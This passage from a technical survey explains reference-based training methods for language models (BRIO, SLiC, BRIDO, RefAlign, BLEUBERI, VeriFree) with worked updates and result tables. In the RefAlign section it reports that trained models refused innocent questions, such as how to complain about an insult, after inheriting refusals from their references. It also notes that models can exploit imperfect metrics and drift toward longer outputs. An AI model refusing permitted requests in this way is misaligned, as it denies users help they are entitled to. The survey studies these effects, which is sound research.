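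The selection is still crude. The 79.63% comes from pairs of best and worst candidates, which are the easiest to tell apart. Across all 16 of its own candidates, the rank correlation between BRIO's probabilities and ROUGE was only 0.18, up from 0.05 for BART. (A perfect ordering would give 1.)

Ranking can also remove a fault that matching would preserve. The phrase "click here", left over from web pages, occurs in 331 of the 11,490 test references, or about 3%. BART wrote it in 96 summaries and BRIO in none. A model that matched the references perfectly would write it about 3% of the time. Under ranking, a candidate with the phrase usually scores worse than one without it, because most references don't contain it, so the model learns to avoid it altogether. In this small respect the model ends up better than its references, because only a few of them share the fault. If most of them had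 contained the phrase, ranking would presumably have taught the model to write it every time.

Liu and colleagues also tried sorting the candidates by BERTScore instead of ROUGE. Each version improved on both measures, which they take as evidence that the model isn't exploiting one measure's weaknesses. This is reasonable, but both measure closeness to the same reference, so the check can't detect a fault in the reference.

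After SFT, the method needs few references. With 100 examples, the ranking stage raised BART's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 to 45.81, about two-fifths of the gain from the full set of 287,000. On XSum, it took at least 1,000 examples to get any improvement.

### Sequence likelihood calibration

SLiC, which Zhao and colleagues developed at Google later in 2022, follows the same steps but sorts the candidates without ROUGE. As a language model reads or writes a text, it computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state, and SLiC compares the hidden states of the candidate with those of the reference:

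$$s(\hat{y}, y^*; x) = \sum_{n \in \{1,2,4,8\}} F_n(\hat{y}, y^*; x)$$

Each $F_n$ is computed like BERTScore's F1, except that it matches spans of $n$ tokens and uses the model's own vectors instead of BERT's. This adds almost no computation, since it needs no second model. It also takes the prompt into account, because the hidden states depend on the article as well as the summary. Zhao and colleagues also wanted to report ROUGE without having trained on it, since a model can learn to exploit an imperfect measure.

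They compared four losses. Write $\hat{y}_+$ and $\hat{y}_-$ for two candidates of which the first is closer to the reference, $s_+$ and $s_-$ for their similarities, and $\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2, \dots$ for the whole list in order of closeness:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_- \mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \beta (s_+ - s_-) - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_- \mid x)\big)$$

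$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \beta\,|i-j| - \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x) + \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_i s_i\, \frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x)}$$

The rank loss takes a random pair of candidates and requires the one closer to the reference to score higher by a fixed margin $\beta$. In the margin loss, the required margin grows with the gap in similarity. The list-wise loss is BRIO's loss without the division by length. The reward loss has no margin and raises the average similarity of the candidates, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

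#### One update by hand

Suppose the model has written "Ice floats because it is" and gives the next word "less" a probability of 0.3, "more" 0.5, and all other words together 0.2. One candidate goes on with "less dense than water", which repeats the reference, and the other is candidate C, which goes on with "more dense than water". Assume that the last three words are equally probable in both, and leave them out of the update. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 in their final experiments, which gives a rank loss of

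$$10 - \ln 0.3 + \ln 0.5 \approx 10.51$$

A language model computes a raw score for every word, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient of this loss is −1 for the score of "less", +1 for the score of "more" and zero for every other score. A gradient descent step of size 0.5 therefore raises the score of "less" by 0.5 and lowers the score of "more" by 0.5. The probabilities become 0.50 for "less" and 0.30 for "more", and the loss falls to 9.51.

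After one step, "less" is more probable than "more", but the loss reaches zero only when it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. That takes eleven steps of this size, after which the pair has no further effect. The first step leaves the other words' total probability at about 0.2, whereas an SFT step on "less" would have taken probability from them as well as from "more".

#### What the ablations found

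As in BRIO, a second term keeps the model from drifting. Zhao and colleagues tried two such regularisers. One is the ordinary SFT loss on the reference. The other is a KL penalty against the frozen fine-tuned copy, summed over the tokens of the reference. With $y^*_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t P_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \log \frac{P_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})}$$

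The table gives the average improvement in ROUGE over the fine-tuned model on four summarisation datasets, for a model of about 500 million parameters. Other settings vary between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Choice | Improvement for each option |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity | ROUGE 3.26%, hidden states 3.20%, word vectors without context 1.64% |
| Loss | rank 4.27%, margin 3.63%, list-wise 3.49%, reward 3.47% |
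| Regulariser | KL penalty 4.09%, SFT loss 4.06%, none 3.48% |
| Source of candidates | beam search 3.70%, nucleus sampling 3.51%, diverse beam search 3.26% |
| Starting model chosen by | perplexity 4.93%, ROUGE 3.96% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the second row that the order of the candidates matters more than how similar each one is to the reference, because the rank loss uses only the order and did best. But the results for the four losses are within a percentage point of each other, and the choice of starting model made a slightly larger difference than the choice of loss. (Perplexity measures how improbable the references are under a model, so choosing the starting model by perplexity means taking the one that predicts the references best.) Sorting by hidden states also did as well as sorting by ROUGE, even though ROUGE was the evaluation metric.

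The third row appears to contradict BRIO, which found the SFT loss essential. Without any regulariser, SLiC kept about 85% of its gain and its models still wrote normal summaries. Neither paper explains the difference, but the size of the margins may be part of it. SLiC stops widening the gap between a pair once it reaches 10 in log-probability, whereas BRIO on CNN/DailyMail requires a gap of up to 54 for summaries of typical length, which could distort the model far more.

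#### Scale and range of tasks

SLiC worked about equally well at every size from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. With five beams, ROUGE-1 rose by an average of 1.8 points in the smallest model and 1.6 in the largest, with slightly smaller gains in between. On CNN/DailyMail, the calibrated 50-million-parameter model scored 45.1, compared with 44.8 for a fine-tuned model ten times its size. On XSum, which requires more rewording, the small model remained far behind the larger one.

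Zhao and colleagues then applied the best settings to the 2-billion-parameter model on eight tasks, all with references written by people. The scores are ROUGE-L:

| Dataset | What the model writes | Fine-tuned | Calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | news highlights | 41.41 | 44.88 |
| XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 41.41 | 42.08 |
| RedditTIFU-long | summaries of personal stories | 23.24 | 25.51 |
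| SAMSum | summaries of chats | 44.83 | 45.89 |
| SQuAD QG | questions about a passage | 52.59 | 53.28 |
| MSMARCO NLG | answers based on given passages | 70.73 | 71.06 |
| WebNLG | sentences from database facts | 62.56 | 65.06 |
| CommonGen | sentences from a list of concepts | 58.82 | 60.13 |

All eight scores rose, though four rose by only about a point or less. The calibrated model also used ten beams while the fine-tuned model used five, which is fair in a sense because being able to use a wider search is one of the method's benefits. Calibration also made some common decoding fixes unnecessary. Removing the length correction from beam search lowered the fine-tuned models' ROUGE scores by about 5% but had almost no effect on the calibrated models' scores. The calibrated models also repeated themselves less often.

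These were among the best scores of 2022, and on XSum the 2-billion-parameter model matched one with 268 billion. They are now mostly evidence about the method. All the models were small by later standards, and each specialised in one kind of text. (A later variant, SLiC-HF, takes the order from human comparisons instead of a reference.)

### Keeping the candidates fresh

BRIO and SLiC generate their candidates once, before the ranking stage begins, so as the model improves, it keeps training on the outputs of an older and weaker version. Liu and colleagues tried a second round with new candidates, which raised BRIO's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 47.78 to 48.01.

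Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Momentum Calibration for Text Generation*, refresh the candidates continuously. They keep two copies of the model. One copy, with parameters $\theta$, learns from a ranking loss much like BRIO's, with ROUGE against human references as the judge. The other, with parameters $\xi$, generates the candidates and slowly follows the first:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

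With $m = 0.99$, the generator's original parameters still have a weight of about 37% after 100 updates, so the generator is always a blend of recent versions of the learner. Zhang and colleagues chose this compromise because both extremes caused problems. When the generator was fixed, the sorting soon became easy for the learner, which usually stopped improving within one pass through the data. When the generator was identical to the learner ($m = 0$), the candidates changed so fast that the training loss stayed high.

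They also changed how the model scores a candidate. On SAMSum, where linguists wrote both the chats and the summaries, the fine-tuned model predicted later words less accurately than earlier ones. So they gave later words more weight in the score. The ROUGE-1 results for each combination were:

| Candidates | Weighting of words | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, as in BRIO | equal | 48.31 | 53.74 |
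| From the current model | equal | 48.30 | 53.70 |
| From the slow generator | equal | 48.88 | 54.10 |
| Fixed | later words count more | 45.79 | 55.07 |
| From the slow generator | better weighting for each dataset | 48.88 | 55.13 |

Fresh candidates helped on both datasets, by about half a point at most. On SAMSum, the weighting accounts for nearly all of the ROUGE-1 gain. The slow generator adds only 0.06 points to ROUGE-1, though it adds 0.8 to ROUGE-2. The same weighting lowered the CNN/DailyMail score by 2.5 points, so it suits only data where accuracy drops towards the end.

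### Ranking by agreement

All these methods trust the reference to do the sorting. Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, found a reason not to. They expected BRIO to invent fewer facts than the models it started from, since exposure bias is one suspected cause of invention. Instead it did worse on QAFactEval, an automatic test that generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article supports the answers. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 80.6, BRIO 65.9 and the references only 48.6. The references often contain details that the article lacks, such as the author's name, and BRIO had moved towards them. (The test also favours summaries that copy from the article, which explains part of BART's lead.)

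So Lee and colleagues let the candidates vote. Their method, BRIDO, keeps BRIO's loss but sorts each candidate mainly by its ROUGE overlap with the others. With $N$ candidates, $R(a, b)$ for the overlap between two texts, and a weight $\alpha$ on the reference (unrelated to BRIO's length exponent), the score is

$$\text{score}(S_i) = \frac{1}{N-1+\alpha}\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} R(S_i, S_j) + \alpha\, R(S_i, y^*)\Big)$$

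The idea is that true facts recur while invented ones differ. If 20 of 32 summaries give the same date for an event and the other 12 give 12 different dates, the common date is probably the one in the article. This fails if most candidates make the same mistake, or if the overlap measure doesn't capture what matters. For the three answers about ice, average agreement by word overlap is 0.55 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.70 for C, so the false answer, C, again scores highest. Three candidates are too few for a fair test, but the example shows that voting by word overlap favors typical wording as well as true facts.

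GPT-4 rated the summaries for consistency with the article on a scale from 1 to 5. BRIDO's best version scored 3.91 on XSum and 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail, which is 6.25% and 3.82% higher than BRIO. Part of the improvement comes from other settings that Lee and colleagues tuned, though. When they changed only the weight of the reference, the consistency ratings were:

| Weight of the reference | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
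| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.89 | 4.58 |
| Same as one candidate | 3.88 | 4.53 |
| Half of the total | 3.91 | 4.62 |
| All of it, as in BRIO | 3.77 | 4.52 |

On this fairer comparison, the gain over ranking by the reference alone is 3.7% on XSum and 2.2% on CNN/DailyMail. Results are best when the reference counts for half, but they are only slightly worse when it is left out entirely.

#### References from language models

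Later work kept BRIO's loss but replaced the human references with summaries by large language models. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) trained BART, a small model, this way, and ranking again beat SFT. A model trained with the ranking loss and GPT-3.5's summaries outperformed one trained by SFT on summaries from GPT-4, the stronger writer. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, it chose the small model's summaries over its own.

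The small model seems to have overtaken its references, at least in the judgment of the system that wrote them, but a language model had also ranked the candidates during training, so the small model had learned from that judge's preferences as well as from the references. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* therefore treats the result as a sign that ranking can optimise a model for a particular judge. The result is weak evidence that closeness to a reference could have the same effect.

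*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) combines this approach with a vote like BRIDO's. Nine large language models each summarise the same article, and GPT-4o mini splits the summaries into short single facts. A clustering program groups facts with the same meaning. Each fact earns one point for every member of its group, and a summary's score is its total points divided by the square root of its length. Voting on facts avoids BRIDO's dependence on shared wording, but the nine models can still make the same mistake.

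Wang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and tested it against human-written summaries. Its ROUGE-1 score was 43.8 after SFT alone. With candidates from the nine models, it was 44.8 after ranking by shared facts, 43.8 after ranking by GPT-4o mini and 43.2 after ranking by ROUGE. Ranking by ROUGE, which is BRIO's original recipe, therefore did no better than SFT here, though it scored a point higher than SFT when the candidates came from a single model. Word overlap may distinguish good summaries from bad ones but fail to rank the good ones. The evidence is weak, because the test set has only 54 articles, the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, and SFT alone came first on one of the other measures.

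### What reference-based scores can't show

Most of the results above are ROUGE scores against references that the model didn't see in training. These scores can show that a model has moved closer to what people wrote, but not that it has become better, because the reference itself would score 100 and a text that improved on it couldn't score higher. With a second human reference, we could check whether the model's answer is closer to the first reference than another person's is. If it were, the model's answer would be more typical, but not necessarily better.

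The ranking methods make this problem worse because they train the model to favor outputs close to the references. BRIO's ROUGE score could rise because its summaries are better or because they follow the conventions of CNN's highlights more closely, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) collected 100 recent CNN articles and 100 from the BBC, and generated summaries with BRIO, with T0 (a model trained on many tasks) and with GPT-3, which received only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences. Three people compared the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst. They received no definition of quality and relied on what they would like to see when browsing the web.

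The participants overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries. Yet on the standard test sets, GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average than the fine-tuned models. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but gaps of 5 points or more had usually matched human preferences. By comparison, BRIO's gain over BART on CNN/DailyMail is 3.5 points.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. Training on XSum had taught BRIO to expect articles without their first sentence, and on complete BBC articles it produced very poor output about 30% of the time. Goyal and colleagues replaced the bad summaries by hand where they could, but some replacements contained errors. The CNN half of the study is cleaner, though GPT-3's summaries there were longer, at roughly 68 words to BRIO's 58. *DecipherPref* (2023), a study of what drives human preferences, found that people tend to favour longer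 news summaries, so length may explain part of the preference for GPT-3. Style probably explains the rest. BRIO's summaries copied more from the article and contained more names, dates and percentages, like the highlights it had learned from, while GPT-3's gave a broader overview.

The participants never saw the references, so the study can't show whether BRIO's summaries are better or worse than the ones it trained on. The papers on BRIO, SLiC and momentum calibration report only automatic scores, and Lee and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare summaries, but both sets came from trained models. *DecipherPref* argues that researchers can no longer assume, without asking people, that a system's output is worse than the reference. The assumption that the output is better also needs to be tested with people.

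## Closeness to the reference as a reward in reinforcement learning

BRIO and SLiC use the reference to sort a fixed set of candidates, and a pair has no further effect once the closer candidate leads by a set margin. Reinforcement learning removes both limits. At every step the current model writes several new outputs for a prompt, and their similarity to the reference is the reward in a policy-gradient update, with the group's average as the baseline. For $K$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_K$ with similarity rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the update is

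$$a_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j, \qquad \nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The number $a_i$ is the output's advantage. The reference affects training only through the scores, so unlike SFT, this method can raise the probability of the reference's tokens only if the model writes them itself.

### One update with two samples

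In the SLiC example, after writing "Ice floats because it is", the model gave "less" a probability of 0.3 as the next word, "more" 0.5, and all other words together 0.2. Suppose that $K = 2$ and the model samples a copy of the reference and candidate C, which has "more" instead of "less". For simplicity, let the reward be the share of the reference's words that the output contains. The copy scores 1 and candidate C scores 8/9, so the average is 0.944 and the advantages are +0.056 and −0.056.

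With the last three words left out as before, the gradient is +0.028 for the raw score of "less" and −0.028 for the raw score of "more". A step of size 0.5 raises the probability of "less" from 0.300 to 0.305 and lowers the probability of "more" from 0.500 to 0.494. In the SLiC example, a step of the same size raised the probability of "less" to 0.50.

The change is smaller because SLiC's rank loss gives the same weight to every pair that hasn't yet reached the margin, while this reward weights each pair in proportion to its gap in similarity. One wrong word lowers the score by only a ninth. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two samples, the advantages then have the same size however small the gap is, so only the order of the samples matters.

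### RefAlign

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, first tested whether similarity to a reference answer could replace a reward model in choosing between outputs. They took 600 prompts, had a language model write three responses to each, and added a rejected or meaningless one. BERTScore and a 7B reward model each picked the best of the four, and GPT-4o compared the picks. With responses from Zephyr-7B, BERTScore's pick won 23.8% of the time, the reward model's won 27.2%, and the rest were ties (including prompts where both picked the same response). METEOR did worse, winning 13.8% of the time to the reward model's 36.3%. BERTScore was slightly worse than the reward model in this test, but it needed no preference pairs.

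Their method, RefAlign, uses this reward:

$$R(y, y^*) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{L + |y|}\right) R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*)$$

$R_{\text{BERT}}$ is BERTScore's recall, $|y|$ is the output's length in tokens, and $L$ is a constant, set to 40 in the chat experiments. The factor in brackets slightly favours short outputs. It falls from 1.007 at 100 tokens to 1.002 at 500, so a rise of about 0.5% in recall offsets the extra 400 tokens.

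Recall by word overlap can't distinguish candidate A from candidate C, the false answer, so the length factor determines which scores higher. With word overlap in place of BERTScore, A would receive 0.905 and C 0.907, because C is shorter. If the model sampled these two, the update would slightly raise the probability of C.

RefAlign clips each advantage, to between −0.1 and 0.1 in the chat experiments, so that one group with widely differing rewards can't dominate an update. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 would give advantages of 0.2 and −0.2, which would be clipped to 0.1 and −0.1. RefAlign needs no reward model and no frozen copy of the model.

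For the chat experiments, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three answers to each prompt and chose the best as the reference. Zhao, Xu and colleagues call human references the gold standard in theory, but they ran no experiments with them. They trained two smaller models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which reports a win rate against a fixed opponent with GPT-4 as the judge. "Adjusted" is the length-controlled win rate:

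| Training | Mistral-7B: adjusted | Raw | Length | Llama-3-8B: adjusted | Raw | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the released model | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,518 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 1,977 |
| SFT on the references | 21.0 | 20.9 | 2,010 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 2,066 |
| RefAlign | 31.5 | 34.9 | 2,379 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 2,433 |
| SimPO on pairs sorted by similarity | 35.9 | 40.7 | 2,492 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 2,377 |
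| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 1,723 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 1,921 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 2,091 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 1,829 |

(SimPO is a relative of DPO that does without the frozen copy.)

The comparison with SFT is the most informative because both methods used the same references. The last two rows, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues quoted from the paper that introduced SimPO, are less comparable. In that paper a small reward model labelled the pairs, while RefAlign's models learned from a 70B model's answers, so the difference between those rows and RefAlign's reflects the teacher as well as the method.

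The method in the fourth row keeps the 70B references but uses similarity only to decide which of two outputs is better. It beat RefAlign by 4.4 points on Mistral and matched it on Llama, so using the size of the similarity gap, as RefAlign does, doesn't seem to have helped.

#### Safety

The safety variant has two references for each prompt, a helpful one and a harmless one. It computes an advantage against each and adds the two, giving harmlessness four times the weight. When the same answer serves as both references, the harmlessness term drops out.

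Zhao, Xu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way and compared it with Beaver-v3.0, which had gone through three rounds of reinforcement learning with separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. GPT-4o judged the two models' answers to 83 inappropriate questions. When the references were the better answers in a public safety dataset, the RefAlign model won 14.46% of the harmlessness comparisons. When the references were answers from Llama-3.3-70B, it won 48.19% and lost 29%. Its helpfulness wins rose from 38.55% to 49.40% with the same change.

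Each question is worth 1.2 percentage points because there are so few, but a change from 12 wins to 40 is too large to be chance. The dataset's answers had obvious faults. One answer labelled safer gives the speed of sound as "between 20C and 40C", and both answers to a question about the user's bank balance invent a figure. A similarity reward favours outputs that resemble the dataset's answers, even when those answers are faulty.

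Other choices also had large effects. With the 70B references, replacing BERTScore with METEOR lowered the win rate in the harmlessness comparisons from 48.19% to 28.92%. Subtracting the helpfulness reward, instead of the group's average, from the harmlessness reward lowered it to 27.71%. Sampling four outputs instead of two gave 42.68%, a drop small enough to be noise.

#### Confidence

In the confidence variant, the model states how sure it is of each answer, and an extra reward encourages it to be surer of answers that are closer to the reference. With $c_i$ for the confidence stated with output $i$:

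$$R_{\text{conf}, i} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (c_i - c_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

Suppose two answers have similarity rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 and stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.4. Both receive the difference in confidence times the difference in reward, $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Half of this is added to each advantage, which changes the advantages from +0.1 and −0.1 to +0.15 and −0.05. The weaker answer gains too, because its low confidence was appropriate. Zhao, Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why the training doesn't always improve accuracy.

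They measured calibration in the usual sense, unlike SLiC's, using expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, simply asking Llama-2-7B for its confidence gave an error of 0.633. The error was 0.018 after RefAlign and 0.186 after CONQORD, a method that trains a reward model. RefAlign had the lowest error for three of the four models, but for Mistral-7B its error was 0.145, compared with 0.023 for CONQORD.

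The very low errors are partly surprising, because the extra reward depends only on differences in confidence. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.1 would earn as much as 0.9 and 0.4, so the formula doesn't fix the overall level. A model can also have a low error without being able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it gives a confidence of 35% every time and is right 35% of the time, its error is zero.

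#### Longer answers and inherited habits

RefAlign's outputs grew longer in every setting with BERTScore. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral's answers became 57% longer and Llama's 23% longer. Models trained by SFT probably write answers about as long as the references, and for both Mistral and Llama, RefAlign's answers were 18% longer than the SFT model's. So the models didn't just learn the reference writer's typical length.

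Recall is the likely cause of the longer outputs. It measures how well the output matches each word of the reference, so a longer output has more chances to match and almost no penalty for words that match nothing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues added the length factor and shortened very long references, but found that both had only a marginal effect. In the safety experiment they also tried EmbedLlama, a similarity measure that doesn't depend on length. The answers averaged 411 characters, against 884 with BERTScore, but won far fewer comparisons. Outputs can also grow longer with other rewards. Beaver-v3.0, trained with reward models, wrote the longest answers, at 1,012 characters.

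RefAlign's models also picked up refusals from Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote the references and tends to answer inappropriate requests with "I cannot ...". After training, their answers to about 3,000 safety prompts split into two clusters, one of which consisted of harmless but unhelpful refusals. Refusals also appeared in answers to innocent questions. When asked how to complain to the management about an insult, the model first wrote that it could not give specific advice on making a complaint, then gave several paragraphs of advice.

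### BLEUBERI

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used a much cruder measure. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and researchers had long considered it unsuitable for open-ended text. To see how well it predicts what people like, they took about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers and choose one. Stronger and weaker language models wrote the references. The percentages show how often each method chose the same answer as the user:

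| How the answer was chosen | Agreement with users |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| 8B reward model | 76.7% |
| 27B reward model | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B model.)

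Extra references help because BLEU counts a word sequence as a match if it occurs in any of them, so differing from one writer's wording lowers an answer's score less. But the writer's quality matters more than the number of references. With a single reference from a very weak model, BLEU did worse than just picking the longer answer. Gemini is a strong model, but its references did poorly, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, so each seems to measure something the other doesn't.

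#### Training on BLEU

The training prompts came from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. People wrote 45.2% of the references in the pool of 50,000 examples, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. More than half of the human ones came from FLAN v2, a collection of older task datasets. Chang and colleagues kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores and trained with GRPO on eight samples per prompt. They trained other models with the 8B reward model in place of BLEU, and with SFT on the same references. The scores are averages over four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

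| Starting model | Before training | SFT, one pass | SFT, as many steps as GRPO | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

With BLEU as the reward, GRPO came close to its results with the reward model on two of the three language models. The case for preferring BLEU to SFT is much weaker. SFT scored lower after one pass through the data, but when trained for as many steps as GRPO, it beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B model, and matched it on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between SFT and GRPO can be entirely fair. Still, the result casts some doubt on RefAlign's ten-point lead over SFT, which may depend on how well each method was tuned.

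The source of the references again made a difference. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 with Tulu 3's own references, 42.9 with o4-mini's, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's, barely above its starting score. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 during training, so BLEU's penalty for short outputs may have outweighed the rest of the signal. Tulu 3's references doing best is encouraging for human data, although only half of them were written by people and Chang and colleagues had also used them to choose the prompts.

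#### Human judgments and factual accuracy

A model trained on BLEU might learn only to match phrases in the reference, so Chang and colleagues had two people compare its answers with those of a model trained with a reward model on 120 prompts. One annotator judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's answer 47.5% of the time and may have preferred the BLEU model's answer less often than that. Both annotators were co-authors, though they didn't know which model had written which answer. The study suggests that BLEU training didn't ruin the answers, but it is too small to establish that the two models are equally good.

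The factual results are more favourable to the BLEU model. VeriScore, an automatic test, splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. On questions about recent facts, the search results supported 63.9% of the BLEU model's claims, 57.2% of the SFT model's and 56.0% of the reward-model version's. The BLEU model also had the highest share of supported claims on two sets of longer answers, by smaller margins.

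These scores measure whether claims are supported, not whether they answer the question. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died. The BLEU model never gave an age, but it earned credit for stating that she had lived through the First World War and seen technological advances. VeriScore also accepted the claim that she lived through the Great Depression, then rejected it when it was repeated in almost the same words.

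### Why a crude measure can work

GRPO compares eight answers by one model to the same prompt, so BLEU only has to score better answers above worse ones more often than not. It doesn't have to measure quality on an absolute scale. Accidental matches with the reference's wording vary from prompt to prompt and should largely cancel out over thousands of updates, while following instructions raises the score on nearly every prompt, so its effect accumulates.

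Many of the differences are also visible in the text. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the world population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer shares the two language headings and the number 6.1 with the reference, and BLEU scores it higher because of those matches. Untrained models make more basic mistakes. When asked for newspaper headlines about a discovery in bio-energy, Qwen2.5-7B produced a question about fruit baskets and some Python code. Almost any relevant reference is enough to teach a model to avoid such mistakes.

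A control experiment with random rewards rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any reinforcement learning improves these models. The 7B model's average score rose by one point, and the 3B model's fell by more than four.

By the same reasoning, BLEU should fail in some cases. It agreed poorly with people on mathematics, where 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer but share no words. As a model improves, its answers differ in subtler ways, and a single "not" or "more" can decide whether an answer is true without changing the score much. BLEU agreed with users when comparing answers from different models, which probably differ more than eight samples from one model do. If the reference contains an error, the reward favours repeating it.

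Training also changed the models in ways that did not come from the references. After BLEU training, 27.1% of the 7B model's answers began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references did. The version trained with a reward model tended to begin with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining. One word has almost no effect on the BLEU score of a long answer, so the reward would do little to prevent this.

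### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Similarity rewards score the text that the model wrote. For models that reason before answering, the reference can instead be used to score the reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the model write its reasoning $z$, then put the reference in place of the model's own answer and measure how probable it is:

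$$R(z) = P_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

VeriFree rewards a piece of reasoning according to the probability the model gives the reference answer after it. Suppose a problem's correct answer is "6". The reward might be 0.9 for reasoning that correctly arrives at six apples and 0.02 for reasoning that ends with seven. The update compares each reward with the average, 0.46, so it makes the correct reasoning more probable and the mistaken reasoning less probable. VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference after each piece of reasoning, in proportion to the reward. This training has almost no effect after the mistaken reasoning, which avoids teaching the model to write "6" when its reasoning ends with 7.

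If only one string is correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward a perfect checker would give. After the correct reasoning, the model would write "6" nine times in ten, so a checker would return 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. VeriFree returns 0.9 every time, which gives the same average with less noise.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from WebInstruct, a dataset of web questions and answers. Every question had an answer of fewer than seven tokens. The probability reward raised the 8B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Reinforcement learning with a separate 1.5B model as the checker reached 65.9%. For the 1.7B model, the two methods scored 46.9% and 47.0%. So the probability reward works about as well as a learned checker, at least on short answers.

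The limit of seven tokens exists because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one improbable token can make it very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. If the token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 increases the product fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, so that reasoning isn't rewarded when the answer was already likely without it.

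On seven reasoning and mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 with RLPR, 52.6 with a rule-based checker and 49.4 with VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues reran on this model. Changing RLPR's reward from an average back to a product lowered its score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, from 55.4 to 33.5. Without a limit on answer length, the product therefore did worse than no training, which scored 41.4.

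#### Why short answers suit these rewards

A short factual answer has few correct forms, so the probability the model gives the reference is close to its probability of being right. An open question has many good answers. If the model is asked why water expands when it freezes, its reasoning might lead to candidate A but make the exact words of the reference less probable. The reward would then discourage the reasoning that led to the better answer.

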